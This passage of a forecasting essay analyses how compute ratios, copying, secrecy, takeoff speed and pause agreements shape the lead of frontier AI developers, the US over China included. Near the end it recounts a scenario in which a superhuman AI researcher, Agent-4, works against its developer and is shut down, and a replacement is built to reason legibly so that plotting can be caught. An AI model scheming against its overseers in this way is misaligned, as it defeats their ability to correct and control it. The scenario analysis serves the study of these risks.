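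Benchmarks can also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. The gap on private benchmarks is nearly twice the gap on public ones, which suggests that open-model developers train on benchmark questions, deliberately or not, or tune their models to do well on them. The analysis suggests that the gap on real work is probably larger still, because leading companies have more varied data and more feedback from customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work despite the attention it received, but they consider the newer GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue.

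Other errors make open models look weaker than they are. People who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and faulty hosting can lower an open model's score. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it did not tune its tests to them. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. That is compatible with a lag of four to seven months, because the American models improved so much in spring 2026.

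### Secrecy when AI does the research

Copying has offset much of the compute gap so far, but it depends on leaders releasing their models and on many people knowing their methods. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to AI 2027, considers methods harder to protect than weights. The most valuable insights from a month of research would fit in about ten kilobytes of text, and about 1,000 people at a leading company know them well enough to repeat from memory. A rival can also learn them by hiring those people.

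Dean expects automation to change this, because once AI does most of the research, the company no longer needs so many people to know its methods. He forecasts that the number of employees with access to the most important recent methods will peak at about 2,000 in 2026, then fall to 200 and to about 100 by the end of 2027. Even among 200 closely watched employees, he thinks there would probably be a spy or someone acting under pressure, so he does not expect reliable protection against a determined state until 2028. In the scenario, China loses its last source in August 2027 and has to train its own models from then on.

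If Dean is right, copying would become harder just as the leader's research was speeding up most. A follower's pace would then depend on its own chips again, and each month of lag would represent far more progress than it had in 2026. Ho points out that leaders could also make distillation harder by keeping their best models to themselves or selling them only to selected customers.

Competition limits how long leading developers can withhold their models. OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 to itself from March 2027, but in July it releases Agent-3-mini, a smaller model distilled from Agent-3, after trailing American companies come close to the capabilities OpenBrain had in January. Agent-3-mini is a better worker than the typical OpenBrain employee, and any rival that could buy access could train on its answers.

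## How many months of lead a compute gap produces

If secrecy stops the copying, a follower has to repeat the leader's research on its own chips. A simple formula turns the resulting difference in pace into months. Suppose that at each level of capability the follower moves at the pace the leader had at that level, divided by R^e. R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and e is the compute exponent. A stretch that took the leader T months then takes the follower T × R^e months, so it adds this much to the lead:

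added lead = T × (R^e − 1)

None of the forecasts contains this formula, so the leads below are calculated from their numbers rather than reported in them. In the racing ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain takes nine months (T), from March to December 2027, to go from superhuman coder to superintelligence. If DeepCent has half the chips, the lead grows by 2.9 months with the exponent of 0.4 derived from the poll of researchers, and by 5.8 months with 0.72, which also accounts for running fewer AI copies. If research speed is proportional to compute, the lead grows by nine months. The table also covers larger compute gaps and a takeoff that lasts three years.

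| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | 9 months, e = 0.4 | 9 months, e = 0.72 | 9 months, e = 1 | 36 months, e = 0.4 | 36 months, e = 0.72 | 36 months, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 9 | 11.5 | 23 | 36 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 20 | 36 | 33 | 79 | 144 |
| 10 | 13.6 | 38 | 81 | 54 | 153 | 324 |

The formula compares the developers' speeds at the same stage of progress, so it can't directly use DeepCent's August 2027 pace, which is half of OpenBrain's on the same date. DeepCent in August is where OpenBrain was in June, when OpenBrain's multiplier was 10. OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 in August, and half of that is 12.5, so DeepCent would be moving faster than OpenBrain did at the same stage and would slowly close the gap in months. In the scenario, however, the gap widens from two months in August to three in November. This implies that DeepCent takes three months to make the progress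 OpenBrain made in two, so it moves at two thirds of OpenBrain's original speed. With half the chips, that corresponds to an exponent of about 0.6.

The formula also helps explain why AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects China to lag by only three to six months through 2028, although it gives the United States 75% of the world's advanced chips in 2024 and China 15%. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the shares at 77% and 12%. With an exponent of 0.72, these national ratios would add 20 to 25 months to the lead in a nine-month takeoff. The AI Futures Project expects a much shorter lag because it compares a national Chinese effort, with 10% of the world's compute, to the leading American company, with 15% to 20%. Those ratios add 3.1 to 5.8 months. The match is partly luck, since the forecast is a judgment that also allows for leaked algorithms.

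### Why growing chip supplies limit the lead

The longest leads in the table are unrealistic because they assume that neither side gets more chips. If both sides' compute instead grows 2.5-fold a year, about the recent worldwide rate, the lead stops growing once it equals the time the leader's compute takes to grow R-fold, as in the compute-only equation. That time is about nine months when R is 2.

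The exponent affects how quickly the lead approaches this ceiling but not the ceiling itself. The table uses an exponent of 0.72.

| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Added lead, 9-month takeoff | Added lead, 36-month takeoff | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 11 | 19 | 21 |
| 10 | 18 | 28 | 30 |

For a takeoff as fast as the one in AI 2027, the correction removes about a third of the lead at a compute ratio of 2 and about half at ratios of 5 or 10. For a three-year takeoff, it removes most of the lead.

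Anthropic, which competes with the companies these measures would hold back, argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act against distillation and evasion of export controls. Under the ceiling, with chips growing 2.5-fold a year, a 12-month lead requires a compute ratio of at least 2.5, and a 24-month lead requires at least 6.3. Both also require an end to copying and enough time for the lead to build up. OpenAI could have that large a compute advantage over one Chinese company, but probably not over a nationalised project.

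The compute ratio can also change during the race. The AI Futures Project thinks that enforcement of chip controls could decide whether the United States has a slight lead in 2027 that falls almost to zero by 2030, or a strong one that lasts beyond 2035. Equal compute alone would erode a lead fairly slowly. If China matched the leader's compute and both kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a six-month lead would take about three years to shrink to one month. Leaks or a Chinese advantage in compute would speed this up.

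### Why a fast takeoff gives a shorter lead and a wider gap

By the formula, a faster takeoff produces a shorter lead in months. This is compatible with the common view that a fast takeoff favours the leader, because the two claims concern different quantities. The example below follows two takeoffs in which the leader's multiplier climbs steadily from 5 to 2,000, once in nine months and once in 36. The follower starts level with the leader but has half as many chips, the exponent is 0.72, and chip supplies are fixed.

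| | 9-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's multiplier after 9 months | 2,000 | 22 |
| Follower's multiplier after 9 months | 190 | 12 |
| Lead after 9 months | 5.8 months | 5.8 months |
| Lead when the leader reaches superintelligence | 5.8 months | 23 months |

Nine months into either takeoff, the follower needs 5.8 more months to reach the position the leader holds at that point. In the fast takeoff, the leader already has a superintelligence at nine months and the follower has an AI whose multiplier is less than a tenth as large, while in the slow takeoff their systems are fairly similar. The lead is longer at the end of the slow takeoff only because the leader has had four times as long to pull away.

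A "durable" lead can therefore mean one that lasts many months or one that is large in capability. A slow takeoff produces a longer lead in months, but it also gives the follower more time to steal weights, buy chips or hire the leader's staff. A fast takeoff produces a larger capability gap that lasts only a few months. On AXRP, Eli Lifland describes a two-month lead during a fast takeoff as a very wide gap.

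He adds that such a gap could widen itself. A company with much better AI gets more value from each chip, so it could buy chips from its rivals. It could also become the government's favoured supplier. R would then rise during takeoff, and the formula would understate the lead. He is uncertain how strong this effect would be. He also now expects a closer race among American companies than in the scenario, because no company has most of the compute. With 1.1 to 1.5 times a rival's chips, a leader would gain between three weeks and three months over a nine-month takeoff.

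### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one input at a time from a baseline with a compute ratio of 2, an exponent of 0.72, a nine-month takeoff and a follower that begins level with the leader. It ranks the inputs by how many months the lead changes across each input's range. The compute range runs from all the chips China can use to those of a single Chinese company, and the shortest takeoff is the bottom of Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval. The last column again assumes growth of 2.5-fold a year.

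| Input | Range | Lead in months, fixed chips | Lead in months, growing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio, R | 1.5 to 7.8 | 3.1 to 31 | 2.3 to 15 |
| Length of takeoff, T | 3 to 36 months | 1.9 to 23 | 1.7 to 8.1 |
| Returns to software research, r | 1.2 to 0.8 | 4.0 to 16 | |
| Starting lag | 0 to 7 months | 5.8 to 17 | 4.1 to 8.2 |
| Compute exponent, e | 0.4 to 1 | 2.9 to 9.0 | 2.4 to 5.3 |
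| Date of a theft | 6 months in, or at the start | 1.9 to 5.8 | 1.7 to 4.1 |

The compute ratio affects the lead most, mainly because nobody knows which chips to count for the follower. The length of takeoff would matter more if its range were as wide as forecasters' real uncertainty. Lifland's median is two years from an automated coder to superintelligence, but on AXRP he put his 80th percentile at about ten. With fixed chips, a ten-year takeoff would add 78 months to the lead. With growing chips, the lead can't exceed nine months, so it would be almost the same for a three-year takeoff as for a ten-year one.

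Forecasters also disagree about how long individual steps of the takeoff will last. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher takes a median of 0.3 years, while the estimates of four forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, averaged 0.55 years. The longer estimate raises the lead gained during this step from 2.3 months to 4.3.

A starting lag adds more than its own length to the final lead. A follower that starts seven months behind and takes 1.65 times as long to make the same progress needs 11.5 months to reach the leader's starting point. Stealing the leader's weights shortens the final lead most when it happens late. In a nine-month takeoff, the same follower would finish 17 months behind without a theft, but 1.9 months behind if it stole the leader's current model three months before the end.

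The exponent ranks low only because the compute ratio in this example is 2. At a ratio of 10, raising the exponent from 0.4 to 1 lengthens the lead from 13.6 months to 81 with fixed chips, so the exponent matters more when the compute gap is larger.

T depends partly on the returns to software research, r, which do not appear in the formula. The table uses Forethought's model with ten doublings of software, the first of which takes the leader 30 days. The ten doublings take six months at r = 1.2 and two years at r = 0.8.

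Near the limits of software, the leader slows down first, and its lead in months again diverges from its lead in capability. Each remaining improvement takes longer, so the follower may need many more months to match the leader, even as the difference in capability shrinks towards zero. The leader's remaining advantage would then be the number of AI copies its chips could run.

### When the follower keeps copying

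The formula fails badly if the follower keeps learning from the leader. The results here come from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models a leader and a follower directly. In the model, the follower's capability grows through its own research, which depends on its chips and the quality of its AI, and through copying, which closes about 11% of the capability gap each month.

Gan starts the follower six months behind a leader that would take 18 months to go from automating coding to surpassing human experts in every field. Compute doubles every six months, and research pace rises with the square root of research compute. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from copying. The follower's own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's at the same capability.

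When the leader halts, copying dries up as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to cover six months' worth of progress. Gan then varies the conditions:

| Condition | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 months |
| Follower advances secretly 24 months into a pause by both countries | 5.7 months |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months |

The second row reflects growth in chips. The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but by the end of it the follower has 16 times as much compute as at the start, and four times the research capacity. In the third row, as in the ranking above, the compute ratio changes the result more than two years of waiting does.

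If the leader never pauses, Gan's equation puts the follower after 18 months at the level the leader passed about five months earlier. The follower's lag has shrunk slightly, even though its own research is so slow, but the capability gap has grown elevenfold. The follower needs another 9.5 months to reach the leader's final level. Without copying it would need 31 months. The simple formula, which leaves out copying and the growth in chips, gives 165 months.

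This result depends on a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and treats as illustrations. The share of progress that comes from copying follows from these two numbers. If chips were the only difference between the developers, a follower researching at 13% of the leader's pace would have about 1/58 of the leader's compute. No estimate of the real gap is close to that. A follower with more chips than that would depend less on copying and would catch a halted leader sooner, as the third row shows.

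Gan also asks how long a lead has to be for an agreement to hold. Each country needs time to respond if the other secretly resumes research, and the less time it has, the more monitoring the agreement requires. With the paper's assumed costs, cooperation is no longer worthwhile once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends how long the pause can last to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also commit to safety research and can verify it, the pause can last 25.5 months. The pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A lasts five years, so under these assumptions it would need much cheaper monitoring, a faster response or further safety commitments.

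### Choices that have nothing to do with chips

A leader can also lose its lead by slowing down. Its lead shrinks by a month for each month it stops completely. A leader with twice the follower's research compute could permanently give half of its compute to safety work and still advance as fast as a follower that gave nothing to safety and copied nothing, whatever the exponent. Gan reaches a similar condition with copying included. If the leader advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader finishes first.

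Most proposed safety rules would reduce the leader's compute by far less than half. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes that legislation would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training runs. At 2%, a tenfold compute advantage would fall to about 9.8. For a nine-month takeoff, the formula gives a tenfold advantage a lead of 38 months, which this reduction would shorten by about three weeks. If the advantage were twofold, a 2% reduction would shorten the lead by less than a week.

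The slowdown ending of AI 2027 describes a choice that slows research much more. In October 2027, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes to slow down, and the company shuts down Agent-4, its superhuman AI researcher, after finding evidence that the system had been working against it. Agent-4 could speed up research 70-fold by then. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English so that people can catch it plotting, but it speeds up research only 20-fold.

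The president then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders accept in return for a place in the merged project. Another 20% of the world's compute is in the United States but stays outside the project because it is in small clusters or runs critical services.

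OpenBrain's research slows at first despite the merger, because its AI is weaker. OpenBrain has 2.5 times as many chips, which makes research about 1.9 times as fast at an exponent of 0.72, but its multiplier has fallen by a factor of 3.5. Its pace is therefore about 55% of what it was, and would be only 71% even if speed were proportional to compute. By December, DeepCent has caught up.

Compute matters more in the four months between December 2027 and the arrival of superintelligence in April 2028. Over those months, the formula adds 8.7 months of lead if OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute, and 2.6 months if it has twice as much. The scenario shows a smaller effect. In February, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. OpenBrain's multiplier had risen tenfold since November, and at that rate DeepCent is less than two weeks behind. If the two were level in December,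 the formula would give DeepCent a multiplier of about 70 in February. This may be because OpenBrain is still slowed by its safer design, which AI 2027 describes as less capable, while DeepCent hopes to find a method of alignment that barely slows it down.

Sabotage makes the close race in February harder to explain. AI 2027 estimates that American cyberattacks, together with the precautions DeepCent takes against them, slow the Chinese project by 25% in December and 40% in February. At an exponent of 0.72, the 25% slowdown increases OpenBrain's relative speed as much as having 1.5 times as many chips would, and the 40% slowdown as much as having twice as many.

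Talent could also change the result before AI takes over the research. The AI Futures Project considers the possibility that China will have two to four times as much research talent as the United States. It estimates that a thousandfold increase in talent of the highest quality makes progress only 25 times as fast, which implies that four times the talent would make progress up to 1.9 times as fast. With AI 2027's lower exponent for the number of researchers, progress would still be 1.6 times as fast, a larger effect than that of having half the experiment compute, which slows research by a factor of only 1.3. From its estimate, the project argues that the talent advantage would hardly matter. That argument is stronger for the period after AI takes over the research, when the number of human researchers no longer matters.
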